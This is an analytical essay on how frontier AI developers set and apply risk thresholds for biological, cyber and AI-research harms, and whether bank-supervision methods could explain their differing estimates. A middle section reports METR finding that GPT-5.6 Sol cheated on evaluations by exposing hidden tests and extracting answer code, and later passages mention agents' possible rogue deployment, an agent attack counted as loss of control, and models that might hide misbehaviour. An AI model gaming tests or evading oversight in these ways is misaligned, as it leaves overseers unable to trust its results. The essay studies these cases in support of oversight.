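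The choice of challenges matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. A developer with only the older set would probably have worried more, while one with only the newer set might have seen no reason to worry. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had passed its alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level.

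### How much harm counts

Developers judge severity before any testing, when they decide which harms their policies cover. OpenAI has two thresholds for severity in force. Its Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the first threshold is 40 times the second for deaths and at least 200 times for damage.

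OpenAI's definition of serious harm became many times wider, but the abilities that trigger its safeguards stayed the same, so the lower bar did not bring in weaker models. The middle biological tier in the newer document has the same wording as the High level in the older one, and the top tiers for biology and cyber match the Critical levels almost word for word. Keeping the same thresholds could be defensible, because an attack that kills 60 people may need much the same skills as one that kills 2,000. But it suggests that the number of deaths plays little part in where OpenAI sets them.

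Developers also build their scales of severity from different things:

| | Lower biological level | Higher biological level | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided |
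| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make known weapons | CB-2: functionally replaces rare expert talent, the limit on new weapons | Results reported separately from the levels |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Critical level: additional expected harm at severe scale | Critical level: enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

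OpenAI and Anthropic assign a higher level when a model helps people with more skill or makes something new possible. Google DeepMind assigns a higher level when the expected harm is greater, and both of its biological levels concern the same attackers. A model that helps novices make a known but fairly limited weapon would reach OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1. At Google DeepMind it might reach only the tracked level, which the company added in April 2026. Before then, such a model would have reached none of the company's levels, though it might have set off an alert.

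Other developers use different categories. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses the model's capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation under xAI's own framework. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework when it chose its five criteria for which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. A risk that AI makes only somewhat more common may therefore never enter OpenAI's most demanding category, however many people it hurts in total.

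Critics have criticized some of the thresholds. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level for cyber vague and the Critical level extremely high. Its main objection is that the High level requires the model to automate attacks, when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before that.

### Verdicts that changed with the threshold

Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but decided after more analysis that it had not. Google DeepMind then revised its framework, saying that it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to pick out the threats that need the most rigorous governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). When it assessed its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the model had not even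 reached the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly better than its predecessors on one set of biology tests and about the same on the virology test, so the lower verdict must come mostly from the new framework. Google DeepMind calls this framework better calibrated to real-world harm. It may be right, since a model that answers exam questions well is not necessarily dangerous, and the company kept the mitigations in place anyway. But an outsider who compared the two verdicts without reading the footnotes would conclude that the risk had fallen.

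Anthropic changed its definition of the higher biological level in May 2026. The earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. The new version requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from beginning to end. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that it had revised the threshold to track the threat better, and in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 it called the change a clarification.

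In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi rejected that description, arguing that the new test is strictly harder to meet because help that falls short of replacing a top specialist no longer counts. He also doubted that a shortage of such specialists is the only obstacle to a new weapon. Anthropic's defence depends on that shortage being the main obstacle. If it is, a model that only speeds up a competent team changes little, and the old wording would have triggered strict safeguards for the wrong reason.

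The dispute soon had practical consequences. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but that it fell short of the higher level. Anthropic acknowledged that the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. Helen King, vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, said in July that the company's models had not reached a critical level, citing evaluations it runs throughout development, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). These statements don't show that the companies disagree about how much each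 model helps a novice, because the companies' levels measure different things.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really disagree about how much saving time adds to risk. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model gave specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro also saved time, but decided that this was not enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. The two findings are compatible, because Mythos Preview was the later model and may have saved much more time. But no public measurement compares the time saved by the two models on a common scale.

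### Levels applied as a precaution

Developers sometimes apply a level to a model without believing that the model has reached it. *System card*, a catalogue entry on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, describes the case that set the precedent in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the uplift its policy warned of, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. OpenAI writes that it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google DeepMind formally labels such models "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level).

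OpenAI used this reasoning for Critical, its strongest cyber level, in August 2026. It said, based on test results and expert opinion, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its next model. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September it classed the new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. Google DeepMind's comparable statements have been milder. ConductAtlas recorded that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, passed the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level.

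These labels make verdicts hard to compare, because "reached" can mean two things. Suppose two developers each think there is a 20% chance that their model is over a threshold. One declares the level reached because it cannot rule this out, while the other declares it not reached because it applies the level only when it thinks this is more likely than not. The first approach is safer from a supervisor's point of view, but she would be wrong to infer that the first developer's model is more dangerous.

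The verdict also depends on how hard a developer tries to rule something out. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A developer could avoid the strict safeguards by running more tests until it was confident, which may be diligence or a search for a convenient answer. The verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think went from "cannot rule out" to "not met" after more analysis, and an outsider would need to see that analysis to know which it was.

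### Likelihood without probabilities

Some developers estimate how likely harm is. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. It then expresses the risk in tiers that describe what the model can do. Google DeepMind drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff to estimate the harm from various weapons scenarios. It called the results "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention. It did not try to quantify the potential consequences of automated AI research.

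Anthropic has stated the most ambitious goal. Since February 2026 its policy has called for Risk Reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the summaries of its system cards still describe the risk in adjectives. In September 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cyber evaluations.

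A label such as "very low" can cover a wide range of risk. In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so two different levels of risk had the same label. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the later move up to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk. There is also no common scale for comparing one company's "low" with another's "acceptable".

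A simple calculation shows why developers hesitate to publish figures. Suppose the expected number of extra successful attacks in a year depends on how many people try, their chance of success without AI, how much the model multiplies that chance, and how many attempts the safeguards stop. All the numbers here are invented, though the two multipliers are within the range Hong and colleagues found for a typical task.

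| | Worried developer | Relaxed developer |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 0.1% |
| Multiplier from the model | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Attempts stopped by safeguards | 50% | 90% |
| Extra successes a year | 0.8 | 0.0004 |

The worried developer expects almost one extra success a year, and the relaxed one expects one every 2,500 years. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, and the multiplier accounts for only a factor of 4. The other three assumptions account for the remaining factor of 500, and better trials of uplift cannot narrow that part of the disagreement about likelihood.

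Developers can affect two of the assumptions by controlling access. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has classifiers that block risky requests in biology and cyber security, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Both could give the same uplift because the underlying model is the same, but the likelihood of misuse should differ. Google DeepMind similarly considers the size of a release and past attempts at misuse when it assesses the remaining risk.

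A developer also considers whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If so, the developer's own release adds little risk. This may well be true of each release, but the total risk can still grow if every developer reasons this way. Once a careless company has released a dangerous model, every other company can describe its own version as a small addition.

### One evaluator, one set of runs, three answers

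An outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that differences in incentives and definitions can't explain every gap between risk estimates. In June, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, set out to measure the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, that it can complete half the time. This measure bears on whether a model could take over AI research and escape human control.

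METR found that the model often cheated. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR then had to decide how to score the attempts that involved cheating.

Suppose that a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, and the task is beyond the model's horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the task is well within it. If the evaluator throws the cheating attempts away, three of the remaining six succeed and the task sits exactly at the horizon. On METR's real data the three rules gave these results:

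| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The three estimates describe the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Each rule for handling cheating can be defended. METR chose its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, before seeing this model, and a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, which is an argument for discarding those attempts. However, discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as success looks the least reasonable, though someone worried about cyber attacks might point out that finding a way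 around the test is itself an alarming skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The judgment is plausible, but the time horizon contributed little to it. An evaluator who put less trust in the trend, or in scores from the developer, could have looked at the same runs and declined to rule out the Critical level.

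METR took the discovery of the model's open cheating as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring, since worse tendencies would probably show up too. But METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. On this reasoning, better behaviour could raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on how far one trusts the monitoring.

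METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

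## Whether the bank methods can attribute AI developers' disagreements

A bank supervisor has shared borrowers, counted defaults and dozens of banks to compare, and she can send inspectors when the numbers don't settle the matter. Anyone who wants to use her methods on AI developers relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The developers' estimates refer to the same quantity.
2. Several parties can assess the same model or scenario, so that true risk is the same for all of them.
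3. Something observable can stand in for true risk.
4. There are enough assessors, with enough variation in their incentives, for leniency to show.
5. Someone sees the confidential reasoning behind the estimates and has rules to judge it by.

If all these conditions hold, a supervisor can divide the gap between two developers' estimates into true risk, defensible choice and leniency. She needs a common quantity, but she may not need every other condition. Shared assessments and observable outcomes both remove true risk from a comparison, so one of them may be enough. Leniency can show up in a pattern across developers or in one developer's stated reasons, so she may need only one of these too.

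### One word, several quantities

The objection to the first premise is that it is false today. Developers choose their own baselines, attackers and scales of harm, so two verdicts of "not reached" may not mean the same thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 developers and found that none published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how harm would occur. Without a scenario, an outsider can't tell what a developer is estimating.

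A company can have more than one measure of what sounds like the same thing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported from METR's analysis that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had meanwhile been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes an experiment in a tenth of the time may still wait weeks for the training run. If one developer published only the first kind of figure and a rival only the second, they would seem to disagree by a factor of six about how much AI speeds up research.

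One could reply that banks also used to define default differently, until rule-makers narrowed the differences. A regulator could likewise tell every developer which novices to test, on which task, against which baseline and with which safeguards turned off.

Some of the material needed to attribute developers' disagreements already exists. Epoch AI, a research group, found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's published biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare across developers. But models with high scores have hardly helped novices finish laboratory tasks, so agreeing on the scores would do little to resolve the disagreement about uplift.

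The premise can therefore be repaired for uplift, but only with rules that nobody has written yet. It is harder to repair for severity, because the number of deaths that should trigger safeguards has to be decided rather than measured.

### Several assessors, one model

Several banks can lend to the same company, but a frontier model belongs to one developer. Its rivals cannot test the version without safeguards, and the developer has good commercial reasons not to let them. The model also changes during assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version come too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Two assessors who tested the model months apart could disagree because they had tested different versions.

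An outside body can get around the secrecy, as METR did between March and June 2026, when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

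The common-portfolio exercise held risk constant, whereas this design holds the method constant. But the supervisor can combine the two. If she divides each developer's estimate of its own model by the outsider's estimate of that model, true risk cancels:

developer's estimate ÷ outsider's estimate = (M × L × e) ÷ (M′ × L′ × e′)

Here M, L and e are the developer's method, leniency and random error, and the marked letters are the outsider's. If the outsider treats all developers alike, an unusually low ratio for one developer reflects an unusual method, unusual leniency or random error. This comparison requires the developer and the outsider to put a number on the same quantity for each company. METR's joint conclusion about four companies does not provide such numbers.

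The other way around the secrecy is to share a scenario instead of a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as being at an early stage, but lists methods that could be used. One method breaks a scenario into a sequence of events, sets a baseline without AI, uses test results to help estimate each step, and then combines the estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

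Giving developers a shared scenario could explain much of their disagreement. In the earlier invented example, the worried developer expected 0.8 extra successful attacks a year and the relaxed developer expected 0.0004. Suppose a supervisor tells both to assume that 50 people attempt an attack each year and that 0.5% of them would succeed without AI.

| Assumptions in common | Worried developer | Relaxed developer | Ratio |
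|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.0004 | 2,000 |
| Number of attackers and their chance without AI | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Also a multiplier of 2 from the model | 0.125 | 0.025 | 5 |

A factor of 100 came from different beliefs about attackers. Developers have no special knowledge of attackers, so a supervisor with access to police and intelligence work could reasonably impose one figure on every developer. The remaining factor of 5 came from the safeguards. The supervisor should let developers keep their own figures for these, because one company's filters may really be better.

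So it would take little effort to make this premise true for scenarios. The exercise would show how much the developers disagree about a hypothetical attack, though, not about their own models in use.

### What a supervisor could count

Bank supervisors can compare estimated probabilities of default with later defaults. The objection to doing the same for AI is that nobody can wait for catastrophes to test the risk estimates, and that their absence so far is almost no evidence of whether the estimates are right.

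If a bank has 1,000 companies in a grade and none defaults in a year, it can be 95% confident that their annual probability of default is below about 0.3%, assuming they default independently. With the same confidence, three years without an AI catastrophe support only the claim that such catastrophes happen less than about once a year on average. Suppose one developer expects a catastrophe every ten years and another every 2,500 years. The chance of three years without one is 74% if the first developer is right and 99.9% if the second is, so those three years are little evidence for either view.

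A supervisor can still observe other things that ought to move with the risk. For uplift, the most direct of these are the results of laboratory trials. The trials need to be much larger than the one Hong and colleagues ran with 153 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group. Testing six developers' models against one group with only the internet would take about 3,000 novices. That would be expensive but possible, and the cost would be small compared with what the developers spend on the models.

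Safeguards are also observable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats over eleven months. If a developer assumes that its filters stop 90% of dangerous requests, but an auditor finds that a tenth of the traffic never passes through them, they stop only 81%. The other 19% get through, almost twice the share the developer assumed. This comparison is the closest thing AI has to an actual-to-expected ratio, and it can be made without waiting for a catastrophe.

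Incidents are easier to misread as evidence. In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse that included cases of scientific researchers using its models to develop biological weapons, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. A supervisor could mark the company down for having such cases or up for finding them. Suppose users of one model make 20 serious attempts in a year and the developer catches 80% of them, while users of another make 100 and its developer catches 10%. The first developer reports 16 cases and the second reports 10. A supervisor who ranked them by reported incidents would wrongly rate the first as riskier and penalise the better monitor.

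Counts made by other parties have their own slant. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The attorney general has sued OpenAI and so has a reason to count generously.

AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's figure of 1.9 for the growth of Anthropic's scores had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

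The closest parallel in banking is low-default portfolios, where banks agreed on how to rank borrowers but not on how risky they were. The same is likely for AI. To the extent that a supervisor can get shared tests, she could probably rank several models by how much they help with a given task, but she would still not know whether the most helpful one raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a hundred or one in a million.

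Banks could at least take the absolute level of default risk from credit rating agencies, which have recorded defaults for decades. No one has such a record of AI catastrophes. Developers need the absolute level of risk to apply a capability threshold, because they must decide whether a model crosses it, not only whether the model ranks above the previous one.

### Six developers and one chance in six

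Bank researchers found leniency by checking whether low risk estimates were more common where a low estimate was more profitable. Suppose there are six AI developers, and the one under the most commercial pressure also gives the lowest estimate of its risk. This would be weak evidence that pressure lowered the estimate. If pressure had no effect, each developer would be equally likely to give the lowest estimate, so the most pressured one would do so one time in six, or 17%.

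Even a lenient developer would often not have the lowest estimate. If pressure makes a developer cut its estimate by a third, and other differences typically move each developer's estimate by a factor of two in either direction, the pressured developer will have the lowest estimate about 32% of the time. That is about twice as often as without leniency, so having the lowest estimate is a reason to look at that developer first, but it is far from proof of leniency.

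The choice of measure makes the problem worse. A bank's capital ratio is a published number with an agreed definition, but commercial pressure on a developer could mean an upcoming stock market listing, a shortage of cash or a rival's launch. If a different developer ranks highest on each of these three measures, there is a one in two chance that one of those developers has the lowest risk estimate.

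The American loan study had only 15 banks, but those banks rated thousands of shared loans, and the researchers could track how each bank's PDs moved as its own capital changed. Developers could also rate many shared scenarios. A developer that gave the lowest estimates on nearly all of them would clearly differ from the rest, but this might only mean that it relies on a stricter kind of test. Tracking one developer over time is harder than tracking a bank, because pressure tends to peak around a launch, when the developer also has a new model with a different true risk.

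A better test would have each of six developers rate all six companies' public models on a common scenario, since developers have a different stake in their own models than in other people's. If nobody favours its own, each developer's rating of its own model has an even chance of falling below the median of the other five developers' ratings of that model. The chance that all six do so is about one in 64. Unlike an ordinary comparison of estimates, this test would detect a leniency that every developer shares towards itself. However, rivals have a reason to rate one another harshly, and the owner knows things about its model that they don't. Even so, with six developers, this test would be more informative than ranking them by commercial pressure.

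### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' policies also let rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

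Anthropic's policy had a comparable footnote for several versions, on the ground that the company would add little to the risk if a rival had already gone ahead. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Banking has nothing like this. A bank can't hold less capital against a loan because the bank across the street has lent recklessly.

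The clauses could make estimates more honest. A developer that may openly relax its safeguards has less reason to understate the risk, and a supervisor would at least learn what had happened from the public acknowledgement OpenAI promises. Amodei and other executives could also reasonably argue that one careful company falling behind does the world little good.

For attribution, though, I think the clauses do more harm than good. They mean that one company's carelessness can lower every developer's safeguards, and comparing the developers won't reveal leniency they all share. A developer's judgment that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk is also a risk estimate, and the developer makes it when it gains most from a low one.

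### Who can read the reasoning

If patterns across six companies prove so little, a supervisor has to rely more on the developers' reasons for their estimates. The EU has the strongest legal powers to obtain them. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to test them, and require changes. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the office a report on each such model, with their reasons for judging its risk acceptable.

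The rules for judging what the office reads are less detailed than the rules on access, because the code asks each developer to set and justify its own tiers of acceptable risk. The office can object that a justification is poor, but it has no set definition to check it against, as a bank inspector has for a PD. The AI Act also has no counterpart to the yearly comparison with peers that Article 78 requires for banks. The office has had full enforcement powers for only four months, so it's too early to tell how hard it will press developers.

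California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The law therefore prohibits what the bank studies call gaming but leaves most honest bias unrestricted.

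State audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 rely on outside auditors instead. How much leniency an audit can detect depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can find that it skipped a test, but she has no basis for objecting if the company passed every test and had set the threshold too high.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because the pledge is voluntary, what evaluators see depends on the terms each company grants them.

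Anthropic's terms are the more generous so far. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

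Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who objects that big banks get whole teams and decades of settled procedure, while six people will struggle just to keep up with the reading. He works for a firm that tests security, but his point about numbers is sound. Bank regulators can also order a bank to raise its estimates, whereas METR, which Anthropic chose, can only publish.

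OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

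Critics quickly pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted one researcher complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

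Apollo's team can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This restriction matters a great deal for detecting leniency, because evidence that a company chose a test for its comfortable answer is likely to come from a conversation. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits in public as essential.

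### What readers of the private versions found

In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that the company's report didn't establish it. The report's argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of it from its own tests. The low estimate was probably right, but comparing the two verdicts would not have revealed that Anthropic's case for it was weak.

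The August Risk Report is a harder case. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

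Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, hardly differed about the number, but they disagreed about what to tell the public when an uncertain estimate falls almost exactly on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading a fuller assessment by her colleagues, saying it looked as though the models had crossed it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

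I lean towards calling Anthropic's "not yet" mildly lenient in presentation, though the estimate behind it is defensible. A central estimate below two supports it, and a company bent on hiding the doubt would not have given METR the private version. But the wording left out an uncertainty that Anthropic had written down, and the omission favoured Anthropic. Nobody could have made even this tentative distinction from the public report.

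Even with access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that a good deal of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

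That is a serious reason, and bank examiners' files are secret too. But depositors don't need to read them, because the examiner can act on what she finds. METR's readers don't have the evidence, and they can't rely on an authority that has seen it and must act.

### Verdicts on uplift, severity and likelihood

The bank methods have the best chance of working on estimates of uplift. A regulator could fix the baseline, the users and the task, and a large trial could test several developers' models in one design. Much of the present disagreement would then turn out to be about definitions, and the rest could be measured. The main things missing are money and somebody with the authority to insist. The method would still work better for novices than for expert teams, who are too few for a trial. Outside access is also weakest for uplift. SecureBio, the biosecurity group reviewing the biological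 chapter of Anthropic's August report, is in the company's lowest access tier and needs its approval to publish, while OpenAI's new assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Supervisors could in time separate true differences in uplift from differences of method, but for now they can identify leniency only by luck.

Most disagreement about severity comes from companies using different scales, so there is no need to attribute it to modelling or optimism. When one policy begins at 50 deaths and another at thousands, neither company has underestimated anything, and a government can end the difference by choosing one scale. Developers may still disagree about how many people a given attack would kill. They could each estimate this for the same scenarios, which would reveal outliers, but for attacks that have never happened there is nothing to show whether the outlier or the other developers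 are right.

The bank methods can show which assumptions cause developers' likelihood estimates to differ, but not whose assumptions are true. A common scenario would remove differences in their beliefs about attackers, and audits could check their claims about safeguards. Even then, two developers could differ by a factor of ten about a rare event, each with a reasonable argument, and incident counts over the next few years are unlikely to prove either wrong. If one of them is being lenient, the evidence will be in how it reached its estimate.

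## Judging the reasons behind an estimate when its accuracy cannot be checked

A supervisor who can't check two AI developers' risk estimates against events can find out which assumptions make the estimates differ and whether each developer had good reasons for the ones it chose. She can recalculate one estimate with the other's assumptions, have outsiders review the evidence, have the two sides argue under agreed rules, and check whether the judgment calls behind an estimate all push it in the same direction.

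### Swapping one assumption at a time

The Basel Committee compared the effects of PD and LGD by fixing one of them at the median. The same trick works for any estimate that multiplies several factors together. Suppose two invented developers estimate how many deaths a year their models would add through one kind of attack:

added deaths = attempts × base success × (uplift − 1) × deaths per success

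Base success is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model. Uplift is the number by which the model multiplies that chance, so an uplift of 1 means no help.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Base success | 1% | 1% |
| Uplift | 1.4 | 3 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Added deaths a year | 40 | 1,000 |

The developers agree about attempts and base success, so the whole gap of 960 deaths comes from uplift and severity (deaths per success). If the supervisor replaces Developer A's uplift with the other developer's, A's estimate rises from 40 to 200. If she then replaces severity too, it rises to 1,000. In that order, uplift seems to explain 160 deaths and severity 800. If she replaces severity first, severity seems to explain 160 and uplift 800.

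Logarithms remove this problem, because multiplying by 5 adds the same amount to a logarithm whatever the starting point. Severity differs by a factor of 5, and so does uplift minus 1, which is 0.4 for one developer and 2 for the other. Each therefore explains half of the gap. A supervisor who prefers plain numbers can average the two orders, which gives 480 deaths each. (This average is called the Shapley value. It matches the logarithms here only because the two factors are equal.)

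Uplifts of 1.4 and 3 count as a fivefold disagreement, not a twofold one, because only the part above 1 adds harm. If a developer puts uplift at 1 or below, as someone relying on the main outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial might, the logarithms are undefined and the supervisor would have to compare the numbers without them.

She can use the split to decide what to ask next. Developer A's 1.4 is close to that trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task, while Developer B's 3 is above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. Developer B may be able to justify its figure, since its model may be newer than the one tested and a real attack has several steps. No trial can help estimate the deaths per successful attack.

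### Misuse models that outsiders can take apart

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that allow this kind of comparison, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each calculates expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers used logarithms to split the change in expected damage among these four factors. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

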